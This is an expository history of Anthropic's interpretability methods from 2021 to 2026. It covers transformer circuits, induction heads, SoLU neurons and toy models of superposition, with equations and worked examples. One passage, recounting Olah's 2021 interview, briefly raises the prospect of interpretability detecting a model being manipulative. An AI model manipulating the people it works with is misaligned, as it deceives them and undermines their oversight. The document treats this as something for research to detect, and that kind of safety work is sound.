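# How Anthropic's interpretability team changed its methods, 2021 to 2026

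## Where the team came from and what it wanted to explain

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to work out how a neural network produces its outputs. A network's developers choose an architecture and a training objective, and an automatic procedure then adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the network performs well. Because nobody writes the rules the network follows, the developers end up with a working system but no explanation of how it works. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude language models, has had researchers on this problem since 2021. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes the team's main project for most of that time as fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, by splitting them into interpretable components and describing how the components interact. In December 2026 the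 team announced that its priorities had shifted substantially, toward research that could help with AI safety soon.

### From tokens to a prediction

Modern language models are transformers, a type of neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), the team's first long paper on language models, describes a transformer's computation as a series of additions to a running total.

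Given the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", the model cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each one. The list has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Each token's position has its own residual stream, a running sum that starts as the embedding. Every later layer takes its input from this sum and adds its output to it.

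The streams then pass through a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer. An attention layer contains several attention heads, which work in parallel and move information between positions. Each head scores the current position and all earlier ones, draws information from the positions with high scores, and adds a transformed copy of it to the current stream. In the example, a head at the position of "in" could bring over information from "Tower".

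An MLP layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the contents of the stream by a matrix, which gives a longer list, typically four times as long. It then applies a function to each entry that leaves large positive values almost unchanged and pushes most negative ones toward zero. A second matrix brings the result back to the original length, and the layer adds it to the stream. Each entry in the longer list is a neuron, which "fires" when the entry is large.

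After the last block, one more matrix turns the stream at the final position into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. A good model gives "Paris" a high score here. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the whole process again. Leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalization, the computation comes to this:

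final stream = embedding + sum of all attention-head outputs + sum of all MLP outputs

scores = output matrix × final stream

Multiplying a sum by a fixed matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term separately and adding the results. Researchers can therefore calculate how much each head and each MLP layer directly contributes to the score for "Paris", though it is harder to work out what that contribution means.

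The numbers in the matrices are the model's weights. Training fixes them, and they stay the same for every prompt. An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token, and it changes with the text. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents. Neel Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* offers examples such as "this text is Python code" and "this part of the image contains a curve". Researchers usually take a feature to be a direction in the space of activations, which is to say a fixed recipe for combining the entries of an activation. For an activation with entries a₁ to aₙ and a direction with coefficients d₁ to dₙ, the strength of the feature is

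d₁a₁ + d₂a₂ + … + dₙaₙ

If one coefficient is 1 and the rest are 0, the direction is a single neuron. A circuit is a set of connected parts that carries out an identifiable computation, such as a few features in one layer and the weights that combine them into a feature in the next.

Researchers can also intervene by pausing the model partway through a run, changing an activation it has computed, and letting the run continue. In steering, they do this to raise or lower a feature and see how the model's behavior changes. This helps them distinguish features that cause a behavior from features that merely accompany it, since raising the latter should make little difference.

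### The Circuits thread

Much of this vocabulary is older than Anthropic and comes from work on images. Between March 2020 and April 2021, the online journal Distill ran a series of short articles called the Circuits thread, whose core contributors worked at OpenAI. The articles were mainly about InceptionV1, a well-known network that sorts photographs into categories. It has about 10,000 neurons, few enough that the contributors planned to go through them one at a time.

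Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, opened the series with three claims:

- Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. They correspond to directions, and people can study them rigorously.
- Weights connect features into circuits, which people can also study rigorously.
- Analogous features and circuits form across different models and tasks. The authors called this universality.

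They labeled all of this speculative and compared it with three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Two of those claims survive in modern biology, and one was badly wrong.

The best evidence for meaningful features came from curve detectors, neurons in an early layer that respond to curved edges at one particular orientation. Olah and colleagues used a computer to adjust an image until it activated a neuron as strongly as possible, and this produced curves. They also collected the photographs that activated the neuron most, tested it on artificial curves, and rotated photographs until one detector's response faded and the detector for the next orientation took over. From the weights on the connections into the neurons, they could work out a procedure for detecting curves. Later neurons that used the detectors responded to shapes such as circles and spirals.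 Finally, they set all the weights of a curve-detecting circuit by hand, following their own explanation, and got neurons that behaved much like the originals, which was unlikely to work by accident. They conceded that they could still have missed something else that rarely activates the neurons.

The curve detectors in InceptionV1 show what reading a circuit involves. The connection between two neurons is a small grid of weights, one for each relative position in the image. When a crude early curve detector and a better one in a later layer prefer the same orientation, the positive weights between them trace out the curve, so the later neuron fires when the early detector has fired at points all along such a curve. When the two prefer opposite orientations, the weights are negative. Olah and colleagues followed a longer circuit through four layers, in which separate pathways for left-facing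 and right-facing dog heads inhibit each other and then merge into neurons that respond to both.

The evidence for universality was much weaker. Curve detectors and one other family of simple neurons had been found in several image networks, including AlexNet and VGG19, but the authors called this evidence anecdotal and said they had not yet done enough work comparing models.

They also reported that polysemantic neurons, which respond to several apparently unrelated things, make circuits very hard to read. One neuron in InceptionV1, which they label 4e:55, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They looked for something that these have in common and concluded that there was nothing, a reading that came under dispute in 2026. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the one weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and the weight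 alone does not show which of them matter.

The network seemed to mix concepts even after it had separated them. In one layer of InceptionV1, the researchers found a clean car detector, which responds to windows above wheels. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs. The researchers called this superposition and guessed, in 2020, that it saves neurons, since cars and dogs seldom appear together.

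### Anthropic and the compiled program

Chris Olah, the main writer of *Zoom In*, had spent four years at Google Brain building tools to visualize networks, and led OpenAI's interpretability team until December 2020, according to the introduction to 80,000 Hours' August 2021 interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. At the end of December 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving, and that he and a handful of colleagues were planning a new project that would probably focus more on research than on products. The project became Anthropic, which Olah helped to start and which dates its founding to the beginning of 2021. Interpretability was part of the plan from early on. When Anthropic (2021) announced a $124 million funding round that May, it listed circuit-based interpretability among its staff's earlier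 research and said it would use the money to develop large systems that are "steerable, interpretable, and robust".

In the team's December 2021 paper, a project that Olah led, Elhage and colleagues wanted to reverse-engineer the computations of transformer language models, much as a programmer might try to turn a compiled binary (the machine instructions a computer runs) back into readable source code. Ordinary software starts as source code, but Olah pointed out in a 2023 talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, that a neural network goes straight from a training objective to its parameters, with nothing like source code in between.

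In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Olah worked out the comparison between neural networks and computer programs in detail. The weights correspond to the program's binary, the architecture to the processor that runs it, activations to the computer's memory, and a neuron or feature direction to a variable, a place in memory that holds one meaningful quantity. The analogy also suggests a way to understand a network without testing it on every possible input, which is impossible because the number of possible inputs grows exponentially with their size. Engineers understand an operating system by reading its code, which is long but finite, and a network's weights are finite too.

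The analogy also shows where the difficulty lies. An instruction such as y = x + 5 means nothing to a reader who does not know what x and y stand for, and a weight means nothing to a reader who does not know what it connects. Olah concluded that finding the network's variables was arguably the central task, and admitted that defining a feature was surprisingly hard. Defining it as a property that people can put into words excludes features that people do not understand. Defining it as any function of the input includes too much, since "car or cat" would then count as readily as "car". Olah preferred to describe features as the independent units into which a representation can be decomposed, or perhaps as the things to which a network would devote a neuron if it had enough neurons. Neither definition provides a method for finding features, and much of the team's later work went into developing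 one.

The team's motivation was safety. Elhage and colleagues observed that developers and users were still discovering unexpected and sometimes harmful abilities in large models years after training. If researchers could understand the models' computation, they might explain known safety problems, find new ones, and perhaps anticipate problems in future models.

In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Olah said interpretability could be useful even if it only partly succeeded. The best outcome was to understand a powerful AI system fully, and so be confident that nothing unsafe was going on inside it. Failing that, researchers might understand one part of a model well enough to tell whether the model was being manipulative at a given moment. If they couldn't do that either, they might still catch some problems some of the time, which would give them a chance to start over, or at least to learn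 how common such problems are. The team's work in 2026 is closer to these partial successes than to full understanding.

In 2021, Olah estimated that the largest circuit anyone had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters. The largest language models had hundreds of billions, several million times as many. Olah was still optimistic, partly because recurring patterns might let one explanation cover many circuits, and partly because society might pay for a great deal of human labor if the stakes were high enough.

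### Aim, unit of analysis and method

Three things can change separately in a research program like this one. The aim is what the team wants to achieve. The unit of analysis is the kind of part into which it breaks a model, and the method is the procedure it uses to find those parts and connect them. The move from OpenAI to Anthropic already shows why it helps to keep them apart. The aim stayed the same, to explain a network's behavior by the computation inside it. The unit changed from neurons to attention heads, which are unlike anything in InceptionV1. The method had to change with it, from visualizing what excites a neuron to algebra on the weights. Later changes came in this order:

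- 2021 to 2022: the team analyzes attention heads, at first in transformers with no more than two layers.
- 2022: it develops superposition into a theory of why neurons are hard to read, on which a model stores more features than it has dimensions by letting them overlap.
- 2023: Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, use dictionary learning, which rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned list, on a one-layer transformer.
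- 2024: the team applies dictionary learning to a production model.
- 2024 to 2025: it moves from lists of features to attribution graphs, diagrams of how much the features active on one prompt contribute to each other and to the output.
- 2025 to 2026: it turns activations into words, among other ways with the paired language models that Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduce.
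- December 2026: the aim itself changes, as Lindsey announces a focus on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, along with new research on model cognition at other levels of abstraction.

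## 2021 to 2022: Reading attention heads in very small transformers

Elhage and colleagues started with transformers that had zero, one and two layers, while GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, has 96. They also removed the MLP layers, leaving the embedding, the attention heads and the output matrix. This made it easier to develop the new kind of analysis that attention heads required. The team had also made much less progress on MLP layers, which they call a major weakness of the work. A typical model in the study had 12 heads per layer and a residual stream of 768 numbers. The team hoped that patterns found in these small models would also appear in larger ones.

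### The residual stream as a shared channel

Each layer reads from the residual stream by multiplying the stream's contents by one matrix, and writes to it by adding the output of another. The stream does no computation of its own, so Elhage and colleagues treat it as a communication channel between layers. A head works with only 64 or 128 numbers at a time, far fewer than the stream holds, so heads can write along different directions without disturbing each other. Whatever a layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it by writing its negative, which some heads and neurons appeared to do.

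Layers read from and write to the residual stream by matrix multiplication, so researchers can combine the two steps. If an early layer writes with a matrix O₁ and a later one reads with a matrix I₂, the product I₂O₁ describes how strongly the first feeds into the second, however many layers lie between them. Elhage and colleagues call such products virtual weights. Virtual weights are useful because the individual entries of the residual stream have no fixed meaning. Someone could rotate the whole stream and adjust every matrix to match, and both the model's behavior and the virtual weights would stay the same.

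Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier MLP layers together have about 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. The paper suggests that the outputs of these neurons must therefore share dimensions in superposition. This is one reason it analyzes separate paths through the stream instead of the stream's raw contents.

### Two circuits in every head

An attention head settles two things, which positions to take information from and what information to take. It has four matrices. Three of them, Q, K and V, turn the stream at each position into three shorter lists: a query, a key and a value. To score position j from position i, the head multiplies the query at i by the key at j, entry by entry, and adds up the results. The softmax function then converts the scores into fractions that sum to 1. These fractions, written Aᵢⱼ, are the head's attention pattern.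 The head averages the values using the fractions as weights, and the fourth matrix, O, brings the result back to the length of the stream. If xⱼ is the stream at position j, then

head output at position i = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ · O V xⱼ

In each attention head, the query and key matrices (Q and K) affect only where the head attends, while the output and value matrices (O and V) affect only what it copies from there and how that changes the model's output. Elhage and colleagues therefore split each head into a QK circuit and an OV circuit.

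In a one-layer model, researchers can express both circuits in terms of tokens. Let E be the embedding matrix and U the output matrix. The product EᵀQᵀKE is a table with an entry for every pair of tokens, giving the score that the head assigns to one token when the other is the current token. The product UOVE is a table of the same size, and its entries give how much attending to one token raises or lowers the score of another as the next token.

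### One layer as a sum of paths

A transformer with no layers just embeds the current token and multiplies the result by the output matrix. At best, it can learn which token tends to follow which, for example that "Obama" often follows "Barack".

With one attention layer, the final stream is the embedding plus the outputs of the heads. Write tᵢ for the token at position i, as a list with a 1 in that token's place and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying the final stream by U and expanding the brackets gives

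scores at position i = U E tᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ Aʰᵢⱼ · U Oʰ Vʰ E tⱼ

where h runs over the heads. This step is called path expansion. Each term in the sum is a complete path from an input token to the output scores. The first goes straight down the residual stream and can only carry statistics about pairs of adjacent tokens. Each of the others passes through one head. Apart from layer normalization, which the paper sets aside, the equation is exact.

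The attention patterns are the one remaining complication, because they depend on the tokens through the softmax function, which isn't linear. Elhage and colleagues deal with this by imagining two runs of the model. The first records every attention pattern, and the second reuses those patterns instead of recomputing them. With the patterns frozen, the scores are a linear function of the tokens, so each token's contribution through each head can be calculated separately, and the contributions add up to the total. But the second run doesn't show why a head attended where it did, which has to be worked out from the QK circuit. The team froze attention patterns in the same way in its 2025 attribution graphs.

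The researchers could read rules from the weights by searching the two tables for large entries. Each rule linked an earlier token, the current token and a candidate for the next token. For example, one rule raised the score of "mind" when the current token was "in" and "keep" had come earlier. Most rules were for copying, meaning they raised the score of a token that had already appeared if it could plausibly come next. By one summary measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer model mainly did this kind of copying.

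The tables also helped explain some of the models' mistakes. A head that supports both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also support "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". The QK circuit links "keep" to "in" and "at", and the OV circuit links "keep" to "mind" and "bay", but nothing in the head links "in" specifically to "mind" or "at" specifically to "bay". Elhage and colleagues found many such errors and valued them as an early case of tracing a model's failures to its weights.

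Whether this counts as full understanding depends on the standard. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues compared this to looking at the weights of a giant linear regression, where the algorithm is no longer a mystery but is far too large for anyone to hold in their head.

### Two layers and the induction head

A second layer lets heads build on the output of earlier heads. A later head's query, key or value can draw on what an earlier head wrote, and these cases are called Q-, K- and V-composition respectively. Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends. V-composition chains two movements of information, so that the pair acts like an additional head, called a virtual attention head. When the researchers removed the effect of all virtual heads from a two-layer model, its predictions got only slightly worse.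 K-composition mattered much more, because it produced induction heads.

Suppose a model has read the four tokens "cat rug sun cat". If the sequence is repeating, the next token should be "rug". A one-layer head at the second "cat" can score earlier tokens only by what they are, and nothing about "rug" itself marks it as the token that followed "cat". Two layers solve the problem as follows:

| Position | Token | Preceding token, as written by the first-layer head | Matches the current token, "cat"? |
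|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | none | no |
| 2 | rug | cat | yes |
| 3 | sun | rug | no |
| 4 | cat | sun | no |

1. **Shift.** In the first layer, a previous-token head at each position attends one step back and writes a copy of the token it finds there into the stream. The stream at "rug" now also holds the information that "cat" came before.
2. **Match.** In the second layer, the induction head at position 4 forms its query from the current token, "cat". It forms its keys from what the previous-token head wrote, which is the K-composition. The key at position 2 matches, so the head attends to "rug".
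3. **Copy.** The OV circuit copies the token at the attended position and raises the score of "rug".

The rule works for any pair of tokens because the head compares and copies tokens regardless of which ones usually go together. To test this, Elhage and colleagues drew tokens at random from the vocabulary and repeated the sequence three times. Knowledge of ordinary language doesn't help with such text, but the induction heads still attended to the token that had followed the current one earlier in the text.

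The researchers also checked the weights. Matching and copying each need a matrix that, on average, maps tokens onto themselves, and such a matrix tends to have positive eigenvalues. All the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues in both the matching and copying circuits. They had picked out these heads for their strong K-composition, but concluded that the result wasn't circular, because strong K-composition could just as well have come with negative eigenvalues.

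One diagram in the paper wrongly showed the induction heads composing with only a single first-layer head. After publication, the team traced the error to a bug in its own software. The corrected diagram shows that two of the induction heads also use a head that attends to the last several tokens. The basic mechanism stands, but the real heads were somewhat more complicated than the minimal version.

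### From toy models to large ones

The follow-up paper, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), went much further and proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large transformers. In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier text in a prompt to better predict later text, without any change to its weights. The team measured it by comparing the model's loss at the 500th token with its loss at the 50th. Loss is a penalty that is high when the model gives the correct token a low probability, so a larger drop between the two positions means the model has gained more from the text in between.

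The study covered 34 transformers. Some were small models with one to six layers, with or without MLP layers, and a separate series with MLP layers ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. At the larger sizes, the researchers could no longer analyze the weights algebraically, so they defined an induction head by its behavior. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, the head had to attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raise that token's score. The researchers still studied attention heads, but they had moved from reading weights to running experiments on whole models, which they compared to neuroscientists' studies of brain development and injury.

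Much of the case rests on timing. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, in-context learning rose abruptly, from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4. (A nat is a unit of loss, and a drop of 0.4 nats means the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times the probability.) Induction heads formed in the same window, and the change was large enough to make a visible bump in the loss curve. One-layer models, which can't form induction heads, had no bump and little in-context learning.

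The changes in individual predictions also fit how induction heads work. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, models got better at completing "Dursleys" once the name had appeared. They got worse at predicting "Mrs Potter" because "Mrs" had been followed by "Dursley" until then, and an induction head would make the same mistake.

The formation of induction heads and the abrupt improvement could still have had a common cause, so the team also intervened by changing the architecture. The change let each key blend in the key from the previous position, in a proportion learned during training. This does the job of the previous-token head, so induction becomes possible in a single layer. With the change, one-layer models showed the abrupt improvement, and two-layer models showed it earlier than usual.

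The most direct evidence came from ablation, or removing a head from a trained model and measuring the effect. Across more than 50,000 ablations, the team found that almost all in-context learning in small attention-only models came from induction heads. Removing these heads also did clear damage in small models with MLP layers, but the result was harder to interpret because a removed head may have been supplying an MLP layer with input. Losing that input can disrupt neurons in ways that have little to do with the head's own role.

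Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their series of larger models, partly because the computation needed for a full set grows faster than model size. They also had only about 15 snapshots of each of these models during training, so two changes appearing at the same time was weaker evidence of a link. As an alternative explanation, they suggested that models may learn to combine heads across layers in general at this point in training, and that induction heads are just one of several resulting mechanisms.

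For large models, "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" relied on examples and on resemblance to small models. In a 13-billion-parameter model, one head that passed the random-token test also attended to the matching words when the same sentence appeared in English, French and German. Another attended to earlier lines that followed the same template as the current one, placing about 65% of its attention correctly. The paper argued that matching on meaning could use the same mechanism as matching on exact tokens. It also noted that all its measurements looked alike in small and large models, but warned against extrapolating across such a wide range of sizes. It rated the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal for small attention-only models, medium and causal for small models with MLP layers, and medium and only correlational for large models.

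Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an outside AI safety organization, confirmed in a comment published with the paper that induction heads appeared reliably in two-layer models. Scherlis replaced the previous-token head's attention with a pattern that always looks exactly one token back, which recovered 99% of the performance lost by removing the head. Replacing the induction head with an idealized induction rule recovered about 65%, and allowing the rule to match two tokens in a row added another 10%. The simple description was mostly right, but it left out part of what the trained head did.

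### How later work revised the claim

Researchers often use "in-context learning" more narrowly, to mean picking up a task from a few examples in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues knew of this usage but chose the broader measure because it didn't depend on a particular set of tasks. The choice proved important. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task itself. Researchers can average these heads' output over, say, pairs of countries and capitals, and insert it into a run where the examples are scrambled. The model often still does the task.

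In 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters, learning from examples depended mainly on the function-vector heads. Scores for the two kinds of head are correlated, so Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads while sparing the strongest function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this hurt learning from examples about as little as removing random heads did. But on the 2022 measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in all but the smallest models. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) reports the same pattern in three more models.

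Yin and Steinhardt also observed that many function-vector heads behave like induction heads early in training, and speculated that the simpler mechanism helps the other to form. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested the importance of induction directly in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. They trained a billion-parameter model with no training signal on the roughly 32% of tokens that an induction head could have predicted. The model became much worse at repeating random sequences, and the abrupt change early in training disappeared. It still learned tasks whose answers can't be copied from the prompt, such as naming a country's capital. When none of the examples shared the correct answer, it averaged 22.1% across 34 such tasks, against 15.1% for an ordinary model. Some weaker induction heads did form, and the main results come from one training run per condition, so the experiment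 doesn't prove that induction plays no part. But it is strong evidence against the idea that the abrupt change reported in 2022 marked the start of in-context learning in general.

The narrower claim, that induction heads copy text, has held up well in large models. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a test in which a version of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B recalled items from a list. After recalling one item, the model recalled the next with probability 0.98. Removing 50 induction heads cut this to 0.28, while removing 50 random heads cut it to 0.90.

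Anthropic's team still uses the QK and OV circuits. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found induction heads throughout Claude Haiku 3.5, a production model. Those in early layers often copy literally, and later ones match more loosely. In one poem, a head at "gleam" attended to the line break after "dream". Its QK circuit had matched the vowel sound, and its OV circuit then copied the line break as a literal induction head would. This supports the 2022 guess that abstract matching could reuse the same mechanism. Finding this evidence required a feature-finding method that the team didn't have in 2022.

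Attention heads, like neurons, can be polysemantic. Luger and colleagues also found a head with three unrelated functions, including linking the two halves of a year such as 1776 and linking the pieces of a long word.

### The neurons the team could not read

Elhage and colleagues had acknowledged in 2021 that their framework explained little about MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. It could only partly explain the remaining third, because many attention heads in a full model read from MLP layers or write to them.

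Path expansion fails at an MLP layer because the function applied to each neuron isn't linear, and freezing attention patterns doesn't change that. In principle, researchers could go back to reading neurons one at a time, as the Circuits thread had done with InceptionV1. The paper gives two reasons to expect this to work. The function acts on each neuron separately, which should make features more likely to line up with single neurons. An MLP layer also has more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions, which should reduce the need for features to share neurons.

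The team found it very hard to form hypotheses about most neurons in language models. The main exceptions were about 5% of the way through a model and often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. Elhage and colleagues wrote that the clearest way forward required neurons that people could interpret individually, and reported limited success in finding them.

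## 2022: Why neurons were hard to read, and the theory of superposition

The team first tried to get readable neurons by changing the architecture. In June 2022, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the activation function, which is the function an MLP layer applies to its neurons. The standard function acts on each neuron separately. The new one, SoLU, makes the neurons in a layer compete:

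SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Here x is the list of all the neurons' values, and the multiplication goes entry by entry. Softmax turns the list into fractions that sum to 1 and gives most of the total to the largest values. A few cases show the effect:

| Before SoLU | After SoLU |
|---|---|
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | about (2, 0, 2, 0) |
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | about (4, 0, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) |

Large values suppress small ones. A feature on one neuron passes through almost unchanged, while a feature spread evenly over four neurons shrinks to a quarter of its size. Training should therefore tend to put features on single neurons.

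Models that used SoLU alone performed like ordinary models 30 to 50% smaller, and the gap was wider for larger models. The researchers then followed SoLU with layer normalization, which rescales the whole list of values to a standard size, and the gap disappeared. The new models, which ranged from 10 million to 50 billion parameters, performed like ordinary models 0.95 to 1.05 times their size.

To measure readability, some of the authors examined 60 neurons from each SoLU model and 60 from its ordinary counterpart, at five sizes, without knowing which model a neuron came from. For each neuron, they had a minute or two to read about 20 text snippets on which it fired strongly and find a single rule that covered at least 80% of the strongest firings. In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 35% of neurons passed in the ordinary models and about 60% in the SoLU models. At 64 layers, the difference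 was smaller, 33% against 42%, and the authors didn't know why. They suggested that neurons in larger models may stand for more sophisticated concepts, which take longer than two minutes to recognize.

The readable neurons gave the team its first real view of MLP layers. One neuron in a one-layer model fired on base64 text, a way of encoding data as letters and digits, and raised the scores of other tokens that look like base64. In larger models, early layers had separate neurons for "die" in German, in Dutch and in Afrikaans. A middle-layer neuron fired on numbers only when they counted people. Some late neurons helped spell out words, such as one that fired on "st" and raised the score of "rag", the next piece of "stragglers".

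### What the normalization let through

Elhage and colleagues suspected that normalization had undone part of SoLU's effect. SoLU shrinks a feature spread over many neurons, but if no other feature is active, normalization enlarges it again before it reaches the next layer. The algebra supports this suspicion, because softmax divides every entry by the same total and normalization cancels any common factor. The division therefore has no effect on what later layers receive.

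One author checked this on a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially as descriptions of body parts. The author sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted that description, using the neuron's values before and after normalization. After normalization, examples that activated the neuron weakly were much more likely to be unrelated to left or right. The test was informal and the author knew which examples were which, but it suggests that many features had moved into small activations, where a researcher looking only at the neurons' strongest activations would miss them.

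The team later lost confidence in the 60% figure for a related reason. A neuron's strongest firings show only whether it has one meaning when it fires strongly, and further experiments made the researchers doubt that they could infer much from this about its weaker firings.

Performance fell when the model could not spread features over shared neurons and recovered when it could again, as we would expect if sharing neurons helps the model. The team called this the first real evidence, though circumstantial, for superposition over other explanations. It is weaker than it looks, because the team had originally added the normalization to make training work better, and some of the recovery may have come from that.

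### A model with known features

Researchers had proposed something like the superposition hypothesis for word embeddings before the Circuits thread applied it to neurons. Two results from mathematics make it plausible that a network could store more features than it has neurons. A space with n dimensions has only n exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n. Work on compressed sensing, the recovery of signals from few measurements, shows that a long list of mostly zeros can often be reconstructed from a much shorter list of numbers.

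Testing the hypothesis on a real language model is hard because nobody knows what the model's features are. In September 2022, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, got around this by inventing the features. Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. A feature is 0 with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Each feature also has an importance Iᵢ, which sets how much an error on it costs. The model squeezes the n numbers into a shorter list h of m numbers and then tries to recover the original:

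h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The matrix W has one column, Wᵢ, for each feature. This column is the feature's direction in the smaller space. The transpose Wᵀ measures how far h extends along each direction, the bias b shifts the results up or down, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W and b to minimize the weighted squared error,

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

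The table WᵀW holds the dot product Wⱼ · Wᵢ for every pair of features. If two features' directions are perpendicular, the product is zero and the features don't affect each other. Otherwise, when feature i is active, it also registers as some amount of feature j. This false reading is called interference.

Without the ReLU, the model does best by storing the m most important features in perpendicular directions and dropping the rest, because the interference from an extra feature would always cancel or outweigh the benefit of storing it. The ReLU changes this by setting negative false readings to zero, and a negative bias lets it do the same to small positive ones.

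### Five features in two dimensions

In the paper's opening example, the model has to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions. When all five are always active, it gives the two most important ones perpendicular directions and drops the other three. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, it stores four as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each is absent 90% of the time, it stores all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

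The arithmetic of the pentagon shows why. Let the five directions have length 1 and stand 72 degrees apart, and leave out the bias. Neighboring directions then have a product of cos 72° = 0.31, and directions two corners apart have a product of cos 144° = −0.81. If only feature 1 is active, with value 1, the readings before the ReLU are (1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31). The ReLU removes the two negative ones. Other inputs work out as follows:

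| Features active at value 1 | Recovered values of features 1 to 5 | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.31, 0, 0, 0.31 | 0.19 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.31, 1.31, 0, 0, 0 | 0.19 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, 0, 0 | 1.69 |
| all five | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 5 |

When features 1 and 3 are active, the strongest reading is for feature 2, which is inactive. When all five are active, the directions cancel out and the model recovers nothing. A model that stored only two features would do better on that last input, with an error of 3.

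These failures from interference matter less when features are sparse, because sparse features are rarely active at the same time. If each of five features is active 5% of the time, 77% of inputs have no active feature, 20% have exactly one, and about 2% have two or more. If each is active half the time, 81% of inputs have two or more.

When only one of the five features is active, at value 1, and each is equally likely to be active, the pentagon's error is 0.19. Storing two features and dropping the other three gives an average error of 0.6. Storing four features as two opposite pairs and dropping the fifth gives 0.2, nearly the same as the pentagon.

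A bias improves the pentagon further. If the directions have length 1.2 and the bias is −0.45, a single feature at full strength comes back almost exactly and its neighbors come back as zero, but a feature at half strength comes back as 0.27 instead of 0.5. The trained models had a slight negative bias and slightly longer directions.

Elhage and colleagues also trained models on five equally important features, each active 5% of the time, and the feature directions formed a regular pentagon. When they made one feature rarer, the other directions first shifted toward it, distorting the pentagon. Once that feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the model stopped representing it and arranged the other four in two opposite pairs.

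### Dropping, storing or overlapping a feature

The switch is an example of what the paper calls a phase change, a sudden jump from one arrangement to another as conditions change gradually. It is easiest to follow with two features and one dimension. Let the first feature have importance 1 and the second importance I, and let both be active with probability p = 1 − S. The model can drop the second feature, drop the first, or store the two in opposite directions. Without a bias, the average losses are:

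- drop the second feature: I × p/3
- drop the first feature: p/3
- overlap them: (1 + I) × p²/6

The first two losses are proportional to p because a dropped feature causes an error whenever it is active. Overlapping causes an error only when both features are active, which happens with probability p². As features become rarer, p² shrinks faster than p, so overlapping eventually has the lowest loss. If the second feature is a tenth as important as the first, overlapping has a lower loss than dropping it once p falls below about 0.18. If it is ten times as important, the model should give it the whole dimension until p falls below the same value, and then overlap the two. At each of these thresholds, the best weights change abruptly from one arrangement to another.

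Elhage and colleagues varied the second feature's importance from 0.1 to 10 and trained ten models for each combination of importance and sparsity. The trained models showed the same three outcomes, with mostly sharp boundaries. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind then solved the version without a bias exactly. He found that when both features are important and often active, the best solution can instead give them nearly the same direction, and part of the boundary is gradual.

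### Regular shapes

The researchers next gave a model 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions. They measured the share of a dimension that each feature received as

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is the direction Wᵢ scaled to length 1. The top of the fraction measures how strongly the model stores the feature, and the bottom adds up everything that shares its direction, including the feature itself. For a corner of the pentagon, this gives 1 / (1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²) = 2/5, as it should when five features share two dimensions equally.

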